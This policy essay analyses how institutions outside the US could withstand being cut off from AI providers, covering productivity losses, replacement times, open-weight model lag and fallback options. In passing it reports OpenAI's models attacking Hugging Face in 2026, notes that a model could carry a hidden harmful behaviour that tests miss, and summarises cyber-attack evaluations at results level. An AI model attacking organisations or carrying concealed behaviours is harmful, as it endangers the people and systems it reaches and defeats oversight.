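The cyberattack on Ireland's health service in May 2021 is a rough comparison for a long interruption, and it shows that work doesn't return to normal as soon as access is restored. Criminals encrypted the service's computers, and staff went back to paper. The attackers handed over the decryption key within a week, but the service needed about four months to restore nearly all its systems. A hospital that lost only an AI model should recover faster, because its computers would be undamaged.

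More direct evidence comes from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all. During the ban, Italian developers' coding output fell by 6.4 per cent relative to the others. Their use of new programming languages, which the researchers treat as a measure of learning, fell by 8.4 per cent.

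An earlier analysis of the same ban compared only the four days before it with the four days after, and found no significant overall effect on output. Bonabi and colleagues point out that software takes longer than that to design, write and test, so a very short study can miss the damage.

The 6.4 per cent is an average over all developers, including those who never used ChatGPT. If only a quarter used it regularly, those users lost about 26 per cent on average. ChatGPT was also much less capable in 2023 and did far fewer tasks by itself, so today's losses could be much larger. But the ban covered only one product, and better substitutes exist now.

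### What people can still do without AI

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) notes that most research on AI at work studies people while they still have the tool. In its own study, office workers lost access to AI models for four days. Few studies have tracked people's skills over a longer period.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave some participants an AI assistant for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning and asked everyone to solve three more. Those who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these, while those who had worked alone solved 74 per cent. But the researchers excluded anyone who had solved too few of the earlier problems, and the AI probably helped some weaker participants avoid exclusion.

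A second experiment avoided this flaw by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 per cent of the problems and the group without AI solving 77 per cent. Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. They chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between them. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and nobody earned more for correct answers, so I would not conclude much from this about a clerk with ten years' experience.

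Evidence from medicine is more relevant to the hospital's problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who looked for bowel growths that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI.

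The Polish study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so differences in patients or season might explain some of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill this way.

People who use AI don't necessarily become helpless without it, because it can also teach them. Marciniak cites a study of 5,172 customer-support workers who resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour with an AI assistant. When software faults made the assistant unavailable, they still did better than they had before they first used it.

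### How long each replacement takes

A customer needs to replace only what it has lost. The times below are rough estimates that assume the customer hasn't prepared and a supplier is willing to serve it.

| Step | Likely time | Usual cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Change which model the software calls | Hours to days | Contracts and security approval |
| Retest prompts and agents | Weeks to months | Too few qualified people to check answers |
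| Move data and cloud services | Months to more than a year | Software that runs only on the old cloud |
| Obtain chips | Months | Shortages and export licences |
| Build a data centre | One to several years | Electricity connections |
| Train a competitive model | Years for a newcomer | Money, chips and experienced staff |

Changing the model can be easy, because many suppliers accept requests in the same format, but retesting takes longer. If an organisation has 40 AI applications, each with 400 test cases, and an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, retesting takes about 2,700 hours. Ten reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on it would need nine weeks, or 18 if they have to revise the prompts and test everything again. At £35 an hour, two rounds would cost less than £190,000, so the delay is a much bigger problem than the expense.

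At 10 gigabits a second, an organisation could copy 500 terabytes of data in under five days. The old cloud company would charge $25,000 to $45,000 for the transfer at typical list prices of 5 to 9 cents a gigabyte. Rebuilding the databases, logins and security settings around the data takes far longer. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein took about six months to move some 40,000 government mailboxes off Microsoft's system, finishing in October 2025, and it still had access to the old system during the move.

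An organisation that wants to run an open-weight model itself may also need chips. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence that lets others run it on their own hardware, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, take up 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them would require at least ten Nvidia H200 chips, and two standard eight-chip servers would be more realistic. At $30,000 to $40,000 a chip, the chips alone would cost around half a million dollars, and a busy agency would need more.

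The wait for chips varies with demand. Buyers of Nvidia's H100 reportedly waited eight to eleven months in 2023, but only three or four by early 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski describe significant shortages of AI processors and memory chips in 2026, so a customer who needed chips quickly would probably have to rent them.

Elon Musk's xAI got its first large data centre running in 122 days in 2024, but it used an existing factory and brought in gas turbines for power. Few public bodies could do the same. Marciniak reports that from 2022 some housing developers in West London were told not to expect an electricity connection until 2037, partly because nearby data centres had taken up the capacity. Ireland now requires new data centres to provide enough electricity generation or storage to match their maximum demand.

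Training a model is the slowest way for most countries to replace lost access. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took under two months and cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training the most advanced models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. After three years at that rate, training a frontier model would cost 8 to 43 times as much. A model may also not be ready for use when training ends. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training.

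### How far behind the open-weight models are

Most customers that lost access to every leading closed model would switch to an open-weight one, so s, the share of work a fallback can take over, depends heavily on how good open-weight models are. The best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, according to a capability index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

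That estimate uses a generous test, in which an open-weight model counts as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. The lag grows to six months if the open-weight model must score higher. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, because developers of open-weight models seem to tune them to public benchmarks and leading companies sometimes withhold their best models.

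*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, supports the first of these concerns. It finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Some of the difference could come from faulty hosting, which audits of open-weight services have found before. The paper also speculates that the gap is larger still on real work.

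Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis tested models on agent tasks such as programming and web research. Open-weight models took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Kimi K3 may even outscore Anthropic's Fable 5 on the same tests. But the firm prefers Fable 5 for its daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

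*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber security, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A full run of the open-weight GLM-5.2 on a simulated network attack cost an estimated $46, compared with $85 for the comparable closed models.

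These sources disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. AISI and SemiAnalysis see open-weight models catching up faster, Epoch AI finds a slightly longer lag than in earlier years, and the 17-benchmark analysis finds that the gap has grown since January 2025. All of them put it at less than a year.

### Routine work and contests

For routine work such as writing discharge letters, a hospital's fallback model only has to meet a fixed standard. If the leading closed model first met that standard in January 2025, an open-weight model ten months behind would have met it that November, and the hospital would have had a usable substitute since then.

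Small models have improved quickly enough to make this plausible. In RedMonk (2026), an open-weight model from July 2023 scored 15 per cent on a test of school mathematics, and one of similar size from May 2026 scored 93 per cent. A model of that size can run on a single graphics card. The test doesn't cover medicine, so the hospital would still have to test the model on its own letters.

In a contest, the capability a defender needs rises whenever its opponent improves. If the defender stays six months behind, an attacker may have enough time to find and exploit flaws that the defender's model can't detect.

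*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. Besides running the simulated network attack described earlier, the testers asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Kimi K3 still scored 32 per cent overall because the test gives credit for intermediate steps, so the score alone makes it look closer to success than it was.

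On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The agencies call the results preliminary.

When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company fought them off partly with open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A government that lost access to frontier models would therefore keep some AI defence. It might do quite well against criminals using the same open-weight models, but it would be in much more danger from a state that still had the best closed models.

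If the leader advances suddenly, the usual lag could be a poor guide to how long replacement takes. AISI measured some of its largest jumps ever in two closed models from April 2026 and warns that its results don't predict when open-weight models will match them.

### A government agency without its model

A hypothetical licensing agency with 4,000 staff loses access to every model from one company but can still buy models from others. Its data and cloud services keep working. All the figures here are assumptions, and each month is treated as four weeks.

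The AI does £10 million worth of work a month. Of this, £1 million worth can wait a month without loss, £6 million worth can fall back to a weaker model, and the other £3 million worth is done by agents that run reliably only on the original model. The agency has the 40 applications described above and has never tested a second model.

On the first day, the software returns errors and managers move staff to the most urgent licences. By the end of the week, the agency has an emergency contract with another supplier. Half the fallback work resumes in the second week and all of it is running after a month, but extra checking wastes £1 million a month. The reviewers finish two rounds of tests in the fifth month, and the last agent returns at the end of the sixth.

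| Period | Work still lost | Loss per month | Loss in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | All except work that can wait | £9m | £2.25m |
| Weeks 2–4 | Half the fallback work, all the agents' work | £6m | £4.5m |
| Months 2–3 | Time spent on extra checks, all the agents' work | £4m | £8m |
| Months 4–6 | A shrinking part of the agents' work | £1.5m on average | £4.5m |
| **Total** | | | **£19.25m** |

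Six months with no fallback would have cost the agency £60 million. It avoided about two-thirds of that, although it had prepared nothing. If the provider had also suspended the agency's cloud account and left it unable to work for an extra month, the total would have risen by about £10 million.

This loss would not deter the ministry in the earlier example, which stays out of the lawsuit only if a cut-off would cost it more than £36 million.

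### When everyone needs a substitute at once

The agency found a new supplier within a week because no other agency was looking for one. Suppose it is one of 100 agencies of the same size that lose the same models on the same day. The remaining suppliers can immediately serve 30 per cent of the demand, and they add another 10 percentage points each month. If the agencies share this capacity equally and each pound's worth of work needs the same amount of it, the agency's loss rises from £19.25 million to £27.75 million, and its recovery takes seven months instead of six.

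If one government cut off most of the good models, the remaining suppliers might meet only 10 per cent of demand at first and add 5 percentage points a month. The agency would then need 18 months to replace its access and would lose about £85 million. It could reduce the loss by hiring people to do some work by hand, but so many agencies would be hiring that experienced clerks would be scarce too.

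Suppliers with limited capacity would probably serve existing customers and buyers with large contracts first. Google reportedly had to ration Gemini even for Meta when no provider had cut off its customers, so a small agency with no contract might wait much longer than average.

Resisting together may make retaliation less likely, but it also makes retaliation more harmful, because all the coalition's members would need substitutes at once. Even if the chance of retaliation fell to 20 per cent, as in the earlier example, a ministry facing the £85 million loss would have an expected cost of about £19 million, just below its £20 million benefit.

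## Which forms of redundancy reduce the leverage

A customer can limit these losses by arranging a fallback before a dispute begins, while suppliers still have capacity to sell. It might sign a contract with a second AI company, keep a copy of an open-weight model on its own servers, or employ a few clerks who know how to write a discharge letter. Some of these options cost thousands of times as much as others, and the more expensive ones don't always protect the customer better.

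### Four tests for a fallback

A fallback makes it cheaper to resist only if it is

- outside the control of whoever is making the threat,
- good enough for the work,
- large enough for the amount of work, and
- ready in time.

The replacement share (s) in the deterrence condition depends on both the quality and the size of the backup. If the hospital group has a second model that can write 90 per cent of its letters but only enough hardware to handle 30 per cent, s is 0.3. The ministry in the earlier example would join the lawsuit only if s were above 0.4. Hardware that arrives after four months does not raise s, though it may shorten the replacement time (T).

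Whether a fallback passes the control test depends on who is making the threat. A second American company passes if the threat comes from Anthropic, but not if it comes from the US government, which has power over both companies.

It can help if the provider knows about the fallback. A cut-off is unlikely to make the ministry give in if the hospitals can keep working, so a visible fallback may reduce the chance of retaliation as well as the damage it would do. But a provider that sees a customer preparing a fallback could offer a discount to dissuade it, or act before the fallback is ready.

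### When both suppliers fail together

Suppose the hospital group has contracts with two providers, and each has a 10 per cent chance of cutting it off in any year. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

Now suppose both companies are American, and 8 of each company's 10 percentage points of risk come from a single government order that would stop them both. The chance of losing both is then about 8 per cent, because the other 2 points add less than a twentieth of a point. A third American provider with the same exposure would barely change this, but an independent provider from elsewhere, also with a 10 per cent risk, would cut the chance of losing all three to 0.8 per cent.

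Whether the ministry should join the lawsuit depends on how likely it is to lose the fallback once the main provider has gone. That chance is 10 per cent if the risks are independent and 80 per cent if they are shared. If retaliation follows the same pattern, a fallback that can do 60 per cent of the work will on average replace 54 per cent in the independent case and only 12 per cent in the shared case. The expected cost of joining is then £15.8 million in the independent case and £28.4 million in the shared case, compared with a benefit of £20 million. With this fallback, the ministry should join only if the chance of losing the fallback after losing the main provider is below one in three.

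Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a customer can at least look for shared causes, such as a common government, cloud company or chip supplier.

### A second provider

A tested second provider is usually the cheapest protection against a company acting alone. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one under American and one under Chinese jurisdiction, and to keep an open-weight model. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president similarly told national security agencies to draw on diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

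A contract without testing achieves much less. In the licensing agency example, £13.5 million of the £19.25 million loss came from agents that were idle while staff adapted and retested them for another model. Testing four times a year, at about £93,000 a round, would cost roughly £370,000. If the yearly chance of a cut-off is 10 per cent, the loss from idle agents averages £1.35 million a year. Testing is therefore worth the money even without any political benefit, as long as the agents can do their work on the second model once staff have adapted them.

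Providers outside the United States and China are harder to find. France has Mistral, and Canada's Cohere has moved to acquire the German developer Aleph Alpha. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University survey, found that the smaller companies selling "sovereign" AI all had notable foreign dependencies, such as Nvidia's chip designs or Microsoft's cloud. If an order cut off a customer's access to American models, Mistral might still work, but a long ban on chips could eventually affect it too.

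A Chinese provider would be outside the US government's control, but the hospitals' requests would then fall under Chinese jurisdiction, which few health ministries would accept for patient records.

### Stored open weights

If a hospital has its own copy of an open-weight model and the hardware to run it, no provider can cut off its access to the model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing the weights locally because a government or company can shut down a website or hosting service as easily as a model provider's service. The copy is probably good enough for routine letters, since the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by less than a year.

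The usual obstacle to running a model on one's own hardware is its size. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on groups of 64 or more AI chips. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, 64 chips would cost $1.9 million to $2.6 million, about four times as much as the minimum needed to load the model. Many customers will rent the hardware instead, and so depend on a cloud company again.

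A stored model also needs maintenance. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) warns that updates and connections to outside services can gradually bring foreign dependencies back. For example, a hospital's private model might check drug doses through an American web service, and the staff might not discover this until the service stopped. They could find out earlier by disconnecting the system from the internet for a day.

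Chinese developers make many of the strongest open-weight models, which creates a different kind of dependence. According to CNAS, Chinese models were largely absent from national AI projects before 2025 but now appear in projects in six countries. Beijing could stop its companies from publishing their next models, but it couldn't recall copies that customers already have. A halt in new releases would matter mainly for cyber defence.

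A Chinese model could also contain a harmful behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, and tests might miss it. Keeping the model offline would stop it from sending records to anyone, though it could still give bad advice. American and French models carry some of the same risk, but a European ministry may trust their developers more.

The US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models as well. After reports in July 2026 that it was considering this, a trade group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to officials arguing for continued access. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement in support of open-weight models, which they said defenders need against attackers with advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

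An American ban on Chinese models would probably bind American cloud companies wherever they operate. A European hospital that rented its hardware from Amazon could then lose access to a Chinese model, but a copy on the hospital's own machines would keep running. Customers who want this protection need to download the weights before any ban and check that the licence allows their intended use.

### Running a model is much cheaper than training one

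A country doesn't need to train a frontier model to have a fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski give these rough costs.

| Purchase | Indicative cost |
|---|---|
| Domestic hardware to run models for government and critical services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or field | Less than $10 million per model |
| Staff and facilities to test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
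| A frontier training programme in 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Training a frontier model in late 2027 | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| A cluster of 100,000 AI chips | $3 billion to $5 billion |

Running trained models (*inference*) for one country's hospitals and ministries takes far less hardware than training frontier models, because those institutions send a limited number of requests. The British government's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Isambard-AI can't keep up with the leading companies' training, but it could be useful in an emergency.

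Even so, models trained from scratch make up about 40 per cent of the national model projects that CNAS tracks. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Smaller models can still be good enough for particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the country's Apertus model to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

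A South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom trained a larger model, with 519 billion parameters, in about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, according to the CNAS index. At the prices above, those chips would cost $46 million to $61 million.

For a country that only wants to survive a cut-off, training a model from scratch adds little to storing another developer's weights, since either model can run offline. Training would matter more if foreign developers stopped publishing weights, because a country with skilled staff could then at least build a model as good as last year's. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better methods halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, so after three years the same result would take about a twentieth as much computing.

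### What "sovereign" products change

Governments can also buy *sovereign AI*, a label companies use for products they promise will give a country more control. Meinhardt and colleagues sort the cloud versions by who runs them.

In the simplest version, the American company still owns and runs the cloud but adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers hold their encryption keys outside its cloud and revoke access. That protects against the panopticon effect, because Microsoft can't read the stored data without the keys, but it doesn't stop Microsoft from suspending the service.

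Microsoft and Amazon have promised to go to court against any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that by making this promise, the companies implicitly admit that Washington could issue such an order. The promise also doesn't commit them to keep serving customers while a court decides, and Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order within hours.

In another version, a local company operates the cloud with American technology. S3NS, which the French defence group Thales controls, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's. Local operators can make it harder for the US government to demand data or close one account, but they would still need updates from Google or Microsoft. Only EU residents operate Amazon's European cloud, but it has weaker legal protection because Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries.

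A fully disconnected cloud gives the best protection against a sudden cut-off. It runs inside the customer's own buildings, sometimes without an internet connection, and mainly serves defence and intelligence agencies. But Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about whether some European defence systems are as isolated as their owners believe.

These products protect against different risks, and a government worried about losing service can easily end up buying protection against spying instead. A Lawfare article calls the American companies' sovereign cloud offerings "disingenuous". That seems too harsh for the disconnected systems, but it is a reasonable warning about products that change only where the company stores data.

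OpenAI's programme for national governments offers adapted versions of its models and sometimes help with local data centres, but customers can't own or inspect the models. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 such initiatives by June 2026. They note that OpenAI shelved its data centre project in Britain, which shows that a government can lose planned capacity without a political dispute.

A data centre built at home may still be under foreign control. An American company that runs one in Frankfurt, for example, may have to obey both the German and American governments. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share by value was 56 per cent.

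The study covers projects announced up to late 2024, some of which were only plans. It doesn't identify an operator for 36 per cent of the total value, so the true American share could be higher than 48 per cent.

According to newer CNAS figures, the share of national projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026. But national data centres usually run on American chips, so CNAS concludes that they only move the dependence to another layer.

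This shift can still be worthwhile. When a government replaces an American cloud with its own data centre full of American chips, an order from Washington stops expansion and repairs but does not immediately halt work. The government then has months or years to respond instead of hours.

Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about whole countries in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report by Brookings and a Brussels think tank. They find that almost no country can control every layer, and recommend that governments list their dependencies, diversify the most serious ones and make systems easier to move. Technology companies fund both think tanks, as well as the Stanford institute behind the survey. The advice to accept some dependence serves those donors' interests, but the survey's finding that sovereign products often "reconfigure" dependence goes against them.

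### Chips from another supplier

A ministry seeking a second chip supplier could buy from AMD or Intel, but Meinhardt and colleagues warn that switching from Nvidia may require rewriting a lot of code. Both companies are American, so buying from them would help protect the ministry from Nvidia but not from the US government. TSMC also makes the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and AMD, so one disruption in Taiwan could stop supplies from both.

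A government that buys Huawei's chips avoids American suppliers but becomes dependent on China, and the chips perform less well. The French company SiPearl and Japan's Rapidus may eventually offer more choice. For now, a government's best protection is the hardware it has already installed. That hardware loses value quickly as newer chips appear, so it is better suited to routine work than to competing with a rival that has them.

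### Pooled regional capacity

Small countries can share the cost of reserve computing power. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, compare such a pooled reserve to a car's spare wheel, because it lets a country keep going long enough to find another supplier. They argue that Europe's AI rules couldn't prevent the June withdrawal because Europe had no such reserve to back them up.

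Europe already pools some computing power through EuroHPC, a joint programme that buys supercomputers and shares access to them. The European Union also plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each, but in early 2026 it was still asking for expressions of interest. Together, they would have fewer chips than the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski attribute to one American site, xAI's Colossus 2. In May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

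A reserve needs to cover its members' emergency work, but it doesn't have to match American capacity. Suppose ten countries would each need 1,000 chips in a crisis and share a pool of 2,000. If a provider punishes one or two members, the pool can cover them fully. If an American order affects all ten, each gets a fifth of what it needs.

Pooling therefore works best against a provider that targets the weakest member of a coalition, as Russia did when it stopped gas deliveries to Poland and Bulgaria. It is much less useful when all the members lose access at once.

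The members must also trust one another. García-Herrero and Dutta acknowledge that a country with enough capacity of its own might stop contributing. In a crisis, the country hosting the machines might keep them for itself. Agreeing in advance whose work comes first would help, and so would spreading the machines across several countries. The agreement should cover hospitals, because Europe's shared systems mainly serve researchers and businesses.

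### Portable data and the EU Data Act

A second cloud provider is little use if the hospital can't move its records and software there. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch. A contract can't require more than two months' notice, and the move should normally take no more than 30 days after that. If 30 days isn't technically feasible, the provider can set a longer period of up to seven months. The provider must help with the move, keep the service running during it and hand over the customer's data in a usable form. From 12 January 2027 it can't charge for switching at all.

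The ban on fees will probably do little to make a hospital more willing to resist, because the fees are small next to the losses in the earlier examples. The duty to cooperate helps more, because rebuilding the systems around the data takes far longer than copying the data.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed lighter switching rules for some custom-built services and smaller providers under older contracts. By contrast, the Commission's April 2025 plans for a Cloud and AI Development Act aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years and set a common policy for how public bodies buy cloud services. The European Parliament and the member governments would have to agree to such a law, and the new data centres would take years to build.

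The Data Act protects a customer that leaves while its provider is still cooperating. It doesn't give the customer a copy of the provider's model, and a European court can't quickly restart a service that the US government has ordered a US company to stop. The hospital therefore needs to keep a current copy of its records elsewhere, with decryption keys the cloud company doesn't hold, and practise restoring the records.

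### Work by hand

Manual procedures are the only fallback that doesn't depend on any AI supplier. Staff can switch to them immediately if they still know how, but manual work can't match the volume that an AI system handles.

Suppose the hospital group's AI writes 1,000 discharge letters a day and a trained person needs 15 minutes for each. Writing them all by hand would take about 36 people working seven hours a day. If the group keeps eight trained clerks, they can write 224 letters a day, or 22 per cent. That may protect the patients whom a delay would harm most, but it isn't enough to change the ministry's decision about the lawsuit.

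The clerks can check the AI's letters in normal times and write some themselves each week to stay in practice. A group that can't do this could at least keep simple forms and hold a drill twice a year.

### Promises of access

A provider or government could instead promise not to cut customers off. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent countries ask for published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and remedies if access ends. Reiners also favours a guarantee, but the EU failed to get one in June.

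A promise not to cut off a customer can deter a provider if breaking it is expensive enough. In the earlier example, a cut-off could gain the provider £100 million and lose it £24 million in business, so an enforceable penalty of £80 million would make the cut-off unprofitable. The same penalty wouldn't deter the provider that valued lasting dominance at £50 billion. Contracts also commonly excuse a supplier that stops service because a government ordered it to.

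A government can withdraw a guarantee whenever it chooses, as the United States did when it left the Iran nuclear deal. Woodward and Rogoyski think guarantees are even less credible for AI than for satellite navigation, because private companies control the models and have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

CNAS (2026) argued in April that "rhetorical assurances from Washington alone won't suffice", and recommended confidential computing, which lets a customer use a cloud without exposing its data to the cloud company. This costs more than ordinary cloud computing. It protects against spying but doesn't address the fear that service will be withdrawn.

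A guarantee would be more believable if the guarantor also had something to lose. Europe, for example, could promise to supply ASML's chipmaking machines in return for an American promise to supply models. Each side would then have a reason to honour the agreement, although Europe would also hurt itself by stopping ASML's sales.

Even a modest promise of notice is useful. OpenAI gave Cursor eleven weeks' warning, and the same amount would let the licensing agency finish a nine-week round of tests before it lost anything.

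### Is the duplication worth it?

The strongest opponent of this spending is Jacob Helberg, the US official behind Pax Silica. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, he argues that countries that copy existing technology will waste billions on companies too small to compete, and that American firms will have moved on by the time forty governments have built their own clouds and models. He would rather see trusted partners specialise and trade. He points out that the United States, which had no national champion for 5G equipment, bought from allies and concentrated on the software that ran over the networks.

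He is right that duplication can be wasteful. Tanner and colleagues also warn of public money tied up in systems that few people use. A weaker system can slow adoption too. If the licensing agency moved a fifth of its AI work to a model that was 10 per cent less productive, it would lose £2.4 million a year. With a 10 per cent yearly chance of a cut-off, the £19.25 million loss averages about £1.9 million a year, so in purely financial terms the move would cost more than it saved, even if it prevented the whole loss.

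But the same agency could test a reserve model four times a year for about £370,000 and keep using the better model every day. Helberg's argument is much weaker against such a reserve, since a country can store weights and practise using them without building a national champion. The averages also leave out what a ministry gains from being able to sue or regulate without fear.

His 5G example partly supports the other side. Washington had effectively shut Huawei out of American networks because it didn't want to depend on a company under Beijing's jurisdiction, and it paid small carriers to replace the equipment. It was willing to depend on suppliers in Sweden, Finland and South Korea, countries that were unlikely to use the networks to coerce it. Europeans who worry about American AI are applying a similar test to the United States.

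### Matching the fallback to the threat

No single fallback works against every kind of pressure, so this table ranks the options for each kind, assuming the dependent party is outside the United States.

| Pressure | Most useful | Next best | Little help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company cuts off a customer | Tested second provider | Stored weights, portable data, contract penalties | Local data centre running the same company's model |
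| One company quietly slows or weakens its service | Second provider that already does some of the work | Stored weights on the customer's machines | Guarantees, because a breach is hard to prove |
| Washington orders American companies to stop service | Stored weights on domestic hardware | Foreign provider, pooled capacity, manual work for urgent cases | Second American provider |
| Washington stops chip exports | Chips already installed | Pooled capacity, non-American chips | Portable data |
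| The provider studies usage records | Models on the customer's machines | Customer-held encryption keys, for stored data | Guarantees, because misuse is hard to detect |
| An opponent with frontier AI attacks | Another source of frontier AI | Current open weights, pooled capacity | Manual procedures |

If one government controls every good supplier, there may be no other source of frontier AI. Stored weights would then keep the hospitals running but leave the ministry's cyber defence team behind its opponent. Guarantees are weak, but they may be the best this team can get.

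The hospital group and the ministry also have different reasons to pay. A second provider protects the hospitals from ordinary failures, so their managers might pay for one anyway. Domestic hardware for stored weights mainly protects them from a dispute between governments, which is outside their control. If the ministry wants the freedom to oppose a provider or its government, it will probably have to pay for that hardware itself.
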